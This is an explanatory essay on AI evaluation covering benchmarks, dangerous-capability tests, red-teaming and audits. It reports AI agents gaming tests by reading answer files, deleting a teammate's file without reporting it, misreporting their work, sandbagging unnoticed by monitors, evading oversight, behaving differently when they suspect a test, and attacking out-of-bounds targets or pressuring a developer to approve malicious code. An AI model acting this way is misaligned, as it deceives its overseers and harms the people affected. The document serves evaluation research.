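Later work suggests that the problem depends on the kind of safety being measured. Davies found that resistance to jailbreaks depends little on general ability, so it passes the test that many older benchmarks failed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same quality give similar rankings, and discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities do not. A safety benchmark that ranks models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does would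 fail the discriminant check.

### How good benchmarks go bad

A benchmark can be valid when it comes out and lose its value later. The most familiar cause is contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where benchmarks are also published. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason and has probably inflated GSM8K scores over the years.

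Reusing old material makes contamination more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review took some data from earlier benchmarks. They recommend keeping some questions secret and checking new questions against common training data. NIST has gone further with a programme that tests models entirely on data their developers haven't seen. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch in July, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that it will begin with models that handle both images and text. However, outsiders can't inspect secret questions for errors or bias, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

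Agents with internet access can look up answers they haven't memorised. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts for cheating. In the basic version, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but didn't end it. NIST links such behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success and the model may find unintended ways to get the reward. The 41.5% pass rate is much too high as a measure of hacking skill, although finding the answer key does show a different skill.

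A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to 100%, so it can no longer rank them. Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as saturated when Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has got worse, but a new record of 99% on it means little. Saturation also doesn't mean that models have mastered the underlying skill, because the benchmark's hardest questions may be much easier than the hardest real-world problems.

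Selective reporting can mislead readers even when each individual score is correct. Developers choose which benchmarks appear in a launch announcement, and different companies choose different ones. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent benchmarks. If its model has a 2.5% chance of a statistically significant win on each, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The company could publish that result alone, with a correct margin of error, and readers would wrongly conclude that its model was better. Readers need to know which tests the company ran as well as the results it published.

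### A ranking of agents that cheat

Gray Swan is a security company best known for public contests in which people try to break AI models. In December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of benchmarks that compares models on hazards including reward hacking and help with chemical and biological weapons. The company keeps the questions private and promises to publish every result.

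The reward-hacking benchmark tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, calculates how often the agent cheated, and averages that rate over the 25 scenarios.

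OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This is good evidence that some of these agents cheat far more readily than others in situations of this kind. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised has a reason to prefer one from the top of the list, and a developer whose agent is near the bottom has a problem to explain.

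The order near the top is much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact tie with Fable 5.2 means little. Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, may not really be worse than either. Gray Swan's researchers also wrote the 25 scenarios rather than drawing a random sample of the work people give to agents, and a confidence interval can't correct for that.

The average also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated once in every 25 runs of every scenario. The owner of the first agent could keep it away from one type of task, while the owner of the second would have to watch it on every task. Gray Swan helps by publishing results for each environment, but a headline with one percentage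 per model doesn't show the difference.

A model's cheating rate also does not show how well it handles other hazards. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, although they had cheated more than the models that did best on cheating. This is a good sign for the benchmarks, because tests of different qualities should produce different rankings, but it makes a single list of "safe" models harder to justify.

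The number of attempts also differs between the benchmarks. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a safeguard breaks in one attempt, and Astra's figures are 1.4% and 2.9%. Faisal gives 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on prompt injection, but that figure covers 15 attempts.

Gray Swan runs its red-teaming contests separately from the benchmarks but uses the contests as a source of attacks. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded. An organiser who had recruited only ten of the others might have reported that red-teamers found nothing. Once Gray Swan has collected the successful attacks, it can run them on every new model in the same way, which individual red-teamers can't do.

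The company has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, but it published the very poor prompt-injection result for Nvidia's model, which counts in its favour.

### Questions for a field study

A benchmark can measure how often an agent cheats in 25 scenarios, but an employer may want to know whether using the agent makes its staff better at their jobs. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) classifies effects by how directly the system produces them. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, such as whether an answer is correct or toxic. Second-order effects result from people using those outputs, and include changes in how they work. Third-order effects are broader changes in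 society.

Benchmarks can show how often a system answers accurately, how fast it runs and whether its responses match what human raters prefer. They can't show whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, or how some types of employment will change, because the tests don't involve people doing their jobs. For example, evaluators have to watch people use a model's summaries to find out whether they are useful, since even an accurate summary may be worthless if the reader has to check the original anyway.

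Schwartz and colleagues would use red-teaming to find failures and field testing to measure how common those failures are in normal use. They note that benchmarks inform minimum standards in regulation but rarely define what counts as "adequate" for a particular policy.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a field study from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work.

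With 8,600 sessions, the standard error on a rate of 2% is only about 0.15 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents, so the rate may not hold for a bank or a hospital. Field studies also have trouble ranking models, because users give different models different tasks. A model whose users attempt harder work may look less honest than one used only for easier tasks. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

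*Reality Check* is a position paper and doesn't test whether its proposed combination would lead to better decisions. Field studies are also slow. By the time researchers have followed a group of workers for a year, the model the workers used may have several successors.

### Official guidance and the case for benchmarks

Some official guidance already treats benchmarking as a separate practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It calls automated benchmarks "a particular type of evaluation" and states that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The draft covers choosing a benchmark to fit an objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, under the draft evaluators should also state whether a benchmark is only a proxy for what they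 want to know.

NIST covers other kinds of testing in separate documents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design tests around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, covers how to measure uplift, the difference a system makes to what people can do.

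The guide to automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and most of the extra problems of testing agents. Its scope is therefore much clearer than that of a text that requires "testing and evaluation" in general. But the guide also excludes the interpretation of results, where policymakers are most likely to go wrong.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticized the draft for staying too close to accuracy, which it argued is not enough on its own to judge agents. It also argued that performance on a benchmark can differ from performance in deployment. A business could plan around an agent that succeeds on the same 80% of tasks every time much more easily than one that also succeeds on 80% but fails unpredictably on any of them.

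Benchmarks still do some things that the other practices do badly. Another laboratory can check a result by using the same questions and settings, whereas red-teaming relies on individual hunches that nobody can rerun. Benchmarks are also cheap enough to run on each new model, and even on each version during training. Their results are comparable because every model gets the same tasks. The six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, by contrast, provided no basis for ranking the models.

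NIST similarly argues that benchmarks are especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. A hospital that can't afford a team of specialists can still test three products on a few hundred questions from its own work and drop the worst one. It would choose better this way than from sales brochures, though the result wouldn't prove that the top-scoring product is safe.

FAR.AI's security leaderboard is in effect a benchmark of safeguards, because it tests every model against the same list of jailbreaks. It also shares a weakness of benchmarks, since developers can train against known attacks. Whoever maintains such a list has to keep adding to it, which makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

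## Dangerous-capability evaluations: finding out the most a model can do

### From a risk scenario to a decision

Someone worried that criminals will use a model against a power company needs to know the most it could do for a person who is trying hard. Testers look for this with dangerous-capability evaluations, whereas a benchmark score describes how a model did on set tasks under set conditions. A recent evaluation from UK AISI, on whether OpenAI's models can hack a well-defended company, went through all the usual steps.

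Such a test addresses the risk that a criminal with little hacking skill could give a model a goal, such as stealing a company's research, and have the model carry out the attack.

The developer turns the scenario into a threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which is a frontier AI framework, a published document on how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its strongest models. Some laws now require developers to have one. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given "only a high level desired goal".

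Testers can't have a model attack a real bank, so they build a proxy task that should require the same abilities. UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find, so a model has to discover a way in that the designers didn't intend.

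The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. Testers may write better prompts, supply tools, train the model further on similar tasks or give it a larger computing budget. For Zero Energy, the testers also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because refusals would have hidden the model's skill.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes came from its fastest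 run.

Finally, the evaluators compare the score with the threshold, after adding a safety margin for anything their testing may have missed. Both Astra models had succeeded, so UK AISI needed no margin for them. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly on the criterion about end-to-end attacks. The other criterion, that a model finds flaws in "many" real systems, can't be established with one simulated network. OpenAI made the release decision and launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone seeking broader access.

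### Why a failure proves less than a success

GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacks the skill, or because it needed more time, a different prompt or more tokens (the chunks of text used to measure a model's work). UK AISI acknowledges all of these possibilities, according to Thesis9. A successful break-in shows that the model has the skill, provided it didn't cheat. The score is therefore a lower bound on capability, or "a floor, not a ceiling", as UK AISI describes its Zero Energy results. The model may be able to do much more.

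The institute reasoned in the same way in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. This older range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack would take humans about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. UK AISI concluded that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking such networks on its own once it had access, and noted that more computing power might improve its performance.

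The model completed the 32-step attack in three of its ten attempts, although it averaged only 22 steps. The best runs matter more than the average for establishing what a model can do, because an attacker can also try ten times.

Mythos failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial controls, so its failure is no evidence of whether it could have sabotaged them.

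Even a perfect score gives only a lower bound on reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs were independent and each succeeded with probability *q*, the chance that all 12 would succeed is *q*¹², which falls to 5% at *q* ≈ 0.78. Twelve out of twelve is thus compatible with a model that fails on this range about one time in five. This hardly matters for the safety decision, since a criminal whose first attempt fails can pay for another.

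The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better-resourced attempt would draw out. Nobody can measure it exactly without already having made the better attempt, but testers can look for signs of it. If a score is still rising at the largest budget they tried, they have probably not found the limit. Mythos Preview's performance, for example, rose with its budget up to 100 million tokens. Testers can also retest an older model with newer tools to see how much they missed.

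Later tests can quickly supersede a negative finding. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it warned that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but added that the capabilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, UK AISI had reported that the same model solved a hardened network in all 11 attempts.

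These findings don't strictly conflict. The targets were different, Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened", and the models on Zero Energy had some access that the institute hadn't intended to give them. Irregular also limited its statement to what it observed. Shortened to "GPT-6 Astra can't break into hardened systems", the statement would have looked badly out of date in less than three months.

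### Adding an allowance before comparing with the threshold

The reasoning about lower bounds gives a decision rule. Let *s* be the measured score, *g* an allowance for the elicitation gap, and *T* the threshold. If *s* ≥ *T*, the model has reached the threshold. If *s* + *g* < *T*, the evaluator can reasonably rule the capability out. If *s* < *T* ≤ *s* + *g*, the result is inconclusive, and a cautious developer treats the model as if it had reached the threshold.

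In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its threshold for dangerous capability at solving 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its new model solves 38%. When the team recently retested its previous model with better tools, that model's score rose from 30% to 44%. The team therefore assumes that the new model's score could also be 14 points too low. Adding those points would bring it to 52%, which is above the threshold, so the team can't rule out the capability.

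The team spends another month on elicitation, with better tools and ten times the computing budget. The score rises to 43%, and further spending adds almost nothing, so the team cuts its allowance to 4 points. The total is 43 + 4 = 47, which is below the threshold. The extra work makes the model look more capable, but it also gives the developer better grounds for saying that the model is below the threshold. A developer that wants a low score has a reason to skimp on elicitation, but under this rule it should then have to add a larger allowance.

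The 200 tasks are only a sample, so the estimate also needs a margin of error. For a score of 43% on 200 tasks, the 95% margin is about 7 points, which raises the upper estimate to 54%, above the threshold, so the conclusion no longer holds. With 2,000 tasks, the margin would be 2.2 points and the upper estimate 49.2%, just under the threshold, but writing that many difficult hacking tasks would be very expensive.

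The weak part of the rule is the allowance, *g*. The developer usually chooses it, and a difference of a few points can decide whether a product launches on time. A very large allowance doesn't solve this, because then every model crosses every threshold and the evaluation no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Readers can judge the choice only if the developer publishes the allowance and explains how it set the value.

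Many thresholds also have no number in them. OpenAI's Critical level is described in words, so evaluators can't add 14 points to a score and compare the result with the threshold. They have to use judgment, but the same logic can still apply. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had only preliminary results, and it didn't wait for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that the model's performance was strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The Zero Energy results later supported that decision.

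### Not the same as red-teaming

Capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's hidden abilities, is easy to confuse with red-teaming because a tester doing the first and a red-teamer trying to get past a refusal may both be typing one prompt after another. In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and industry. In its write-up, CSET calls the distinction between the two practices "particularly unclear" and notes that the terms are "often used interchangeably". Participants generally thought that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but some red-teamers and researchers argue that it needn't.

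The confusion matters most when testers fail to get a dangerous output. Suppose they spend a week trying to get a model to design a dangerous pathogen and fail. The model may be refusing, or it may be unable to do it. Refusal is evidence that the safeguards work, although someone may still break them, whereas inability means the model itself is less dangerous, at least until its next version. If a report states only that "red-teamers could not obtain the information", readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

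CSET suggests that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. With both versions, the results are much easier to read:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the pair of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | Model succeeds | The capability is present and these testers got past the safeguards. |
| Model succeeds | Model fails | The capability is present and the safeguards stopped these attempts. |
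| Model fails | Model fails | The testers found no capability, so they learned little about the safeguards. |
| Model fails | Model succeeds | The elicitation in the unguarded test was too weak. |

The result in the last row can occur, absurd as it looks, when a small team tests the model without safeguards and a large, determined team attacks the finished product. A developer that gets this result should discard the low capability score.

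CSET also observes that people treat red-teaming as a guarantee of safety, and dangerous-capability evaluations are easy to misread in the same way. A model that has "completed" such an evaluation may have succeeded at every test of dangerous capability, as both Astra models did.

### Not the same as a benchmark, even with the same tasks

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which organises the test, verified the 100% run, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

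Both numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. Somebody comparing models needs scores from the standard setup. If a rival scored 80% on it, the rival did better than Astra under equal conditions, and comparing that 80% with Astra's 100% would rank them in the wrong order. The 100% is the right number for finding out the most Astra can do. The adapted setup is fair for that purpose because people who want to misuse a model will also adapt their tools to it.

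The example also shows how large an elicitation gap can be. An evaluator who had run only the standard setup would have underestimated the model by nearly 30 points. An allowance for the gap on a reasoning test can't simply be applied to a different kind of test, such as one in biology, but a developer that allows only two or three points should explain why its case is so different.

The hacking benchmark ExploitBench has a different problem. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on one that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The 100% is a valid lower bound for that kind of task, but the original version is saturated, and contamination may have raised the score. The score on the newer vulnerabilities gives a better idea of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

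### From a simulated network to attacks in the world

The Zero Energy result shows that two models, with no human help, could compromise a network that followed many standard defensive practices and had no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9 reports that they did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this on its ranges before.

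Several conditions limit what the result shows about real companies. The institute had switched off the safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the public product. Safeguards need separate tests. In one, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its rules.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A model that spends 15 hours probing a real network might set off alarms in the first hour. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage while people were defending the network. Irregular measured evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 52%, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it was clearly better than the older model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

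A configuration mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of how well models can move through a network than of how well they can get into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

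Other differences made the range harder than a real target, or at least not obviously easier. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to explore but also no employees to trick.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in these attacks from September 2026, with attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. Yet the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were gaining speed and persistence, and finding victims who had neglected basic precautions. They apparently did not need the ability that Zero Energy measures. The evaluation may be a good guide to what will become possible once models as strong as Astra are cheap and unguarded,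 but it does little to predict how many companies will be hacked with AI's help this winter.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

Zero Energy tested a model working alone. In biology, the worry is usually about a person who gets advice from a model but still has to do the lab work. Uplift studies test how much the model helps by giving similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and comparing their results.

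*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an unusually realistic evaluation. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with help from either language models or the internet alone. Their tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

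So few people in either group finished that the study could hardly have detected a moderate effect on completion, so it does not show that AI gives novices no help with viruses. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

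The trial is strong evidence that models of that period did not turn novices into competent virologists over one summer. It did not test trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Its results also depended on how well participants questioned the models, so the trial has its own elicitation gap.

According to CSET, how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and the network they are attacking. Testing the model by itself can't capture the effect of the network. An uplift study can capture more, but it is slow, like a field study.

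### When the model suspects a test

When a model suspects it is being tested, testers can still learn what it can do, but may not learn how it usually behaves. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, has become very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

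An alignment evaluation tests what a model chooses to do, for instance whether it breaks rules to finish a job. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise in an entirely simulated world and watched whether it attacked targets that were out of bounds. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked Astra to attack those targets, whereas Zero Energy showed what it can do when someone wants it to break in.

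A model's suspicion that it is being tested damages the second kind of test much more than the first. Knowing that Zero Energy was an exercise would not have helped a model get through the defences. But a model can easily behave well because it suspects a test, and then its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it acts in ordinary use.

The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently 96% of the time, because a model can notice a test and carry on as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.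 This measure is more useful than a count of suspicions, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

A model that behaves better in a test may be safer, or it may only have become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

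Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that everything is simulated. This seems right, since the original victim was real and the model had reasoned the same way about him.

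A model can hold back on a capability test, but it can't fake a success, so a high score is still evidence of what it can do. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model underperformed on some safety research work without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a model may be withholding effort, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, and evaluators should allow for a larger elicitation gap.

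### When the tests are too easy

UK AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for a long time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. Like a saturated benchmark, it can no longer show how capable the best models are.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has had the same trouble. It rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were using new, harder tasks. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

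At that pace, horizons roughly triple every six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3). A developer that tests its models twice a year therefore has to start preparing before they are just below a threshold. If the threshold were a horizon of 90 hours, a developer whose best model had a horizon of 30 hours would have one that reached the threshold by about the next round of tests.

Harder tasks are a costly remedy, because getting a good estimate of how long a two-week task takes means paying several skilled people for two weeks each. Many long tasks also have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR added. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

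These results show that models were still weaker on tasks that called for judgment, which matters a great deal for predicting whether AI can take over AI research. The results also depend on judgment, because two researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is useful, but not about whether a model broke into a server. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of AI hype, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

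Once a model passes the hardest test available, evaluators can no longer rule out that it can do harder tasks. The developer then can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It might do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

### What a negative result is still worth

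Negative results can be useful evidence, even though a failed test never proves that a model lacks a capability. The model may have recognised the test or held back, and CSET is right that finding no weakness doesn't guarantee that none exists.

Failing to find a dangerous capability is stronger evidence of its absence when the testers would have been likely to find it. Suppose that before a test, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability. A strong team, with good tools and a large budget, would bring it out nine times out of ten if it was there. If this team reports finding nothing, the chance falls to (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. If a weak team that would bring it out only three times in ten makes the same report, the chance falls only to (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7), or about 23%.

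A model's failure is also informative when another model succeeds under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more tokens or better prompts, but it failed every attempt on a range where its successors succeeded every time. That is good evidence of a large difference between the models, even if nobody knows where Sol's limit was.

It is hard to know whether a team is strong or weak at finding a model's abilities. Evaluators can check by giving the team a model trained to hide an ability and counting how often the team finds it. If the team succeeds in 18 out of 20 trials, its negative results deserve some trust. The check is less convincing for a model that is much more capable than the ones the team practised on, or that hides its abilities in a way nobody planned.

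## Audits: an independent judgment against stated criteria

When a developer reports that its tests found no dangerous capability, its own records would help show how much to trust that result, but outsiders rarely see them. An auditor is an outsider who sees those records and signs a judgment that others can rely on.

### The parts of an audit

Most proposals for AI audits borrow from financial audits. Suppose a wholesaler reports that it owns stock worth $10 million. Its auditor needs criteria, namely the accounting standards on what counts as stock and how to value it. The auditor also needs evidence, such as invoices, bank records and a count of the boxes, and needs enough access to choose which warehouses to visit.

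An otherwise proper audit can fail if its evidence is thin. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. Its auditors had checked the paperwork, which the fraudsters had forged, but had never inspected the inventory. The profession soon began requiring auditors to do so.

Independence means that the auditor can report bad news without serious harm to itself. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an unwelcome opinion could have cost Andersen $52 million a year. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and Andersen collapsed soon after Enron did.

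The audit ends in a standard form of opinion. The auditor may conclude that the accounts are fair, fair except for a stated problem, or unreliable, or may say that it has seen too little to judge. Companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish the opinion. A company can lose its loans after a bad opinion, and an auditor can lose its licence for giving a careless one. Since the Enron scandal, a national oversight board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

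A company that merely announces it has followed its own safety policy has criteria and an opinion, but no independence.

### Where the likeness to accounting fails

Accountants audit a company against detailed standards that it did not write. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who checks a developer against its framework is checking whether it kept promises it chose to make.

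Financial auditors can also confirm many facts with people outside the company. If a company claims to have $3 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank. AI auditors can't confirm a model's capabilities this way, because nobody outside the developer holds a second record of what the model can do.

Financial accounts also cover a completed year, whereas developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Unlike a ledger, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

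AI audits also differ from financial audits in which errors they can ignore. Financial auditors can ignore a missing $200 in a company worth billions, but an AI auditor can't dismiss a failure just because it is rare, since a single failure may be catastrophic.

The threat of disgrace may also work less well. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI audits, cites Andersen's collapse in its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as an example of what auditors risk when they sign. But Andersen's failure came to light because Enron went bankrupt. If an auditor wrongly approves a developer's precautions against bioweapons and no attack happens, nobody may ever find out.

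### Auditing the model and auditing the company

Mökander's review of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), separates technology-oriented audits from process-oriented ones. Technology-oriented audits examine what an AI system can do and how it behaves, for instance by comparing its error rates across groups of people. Process-oriented audits examine how a company governs itself and controls quality.

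Passing a process audit establishes little about the model. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability, to have a committee review the results, and to hold back any model that solves at least 50% of a set of tasks. If the auditor finds that the tests took place, the committee met, and the model scored 38%, the developer has kept every promise. But if the framework doesn't require any allowance for the elicitation gap, the model may still be over the threshold.

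A developer can pass a process audit even if, by its own account, its model is dangerous. OpenAI says both of its Astra models can break into a hardened network, yet an auditor could find that the company followed its framework at every step in releasing them. A developer with a harmless model could also fail a process audit because nobody wrote down who approved the release.

Process audits can answer some questions that testing the model can't. An auditor with access to internal records can find out whether the company ran ten tests and published the best three, or whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm before any customer uses it, because companies use their own models internally. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and decision-making. They also warn against "abstraction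 errors", such as judging a company's overall risk from a test of one component.

### How much an auditor gets to see

When Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?* in 2022, almost anyone could claim to audit algorithms. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations doing audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 of the people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. The lack of shared standards, they found, made it hard to verify a claim that a product had been audited. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

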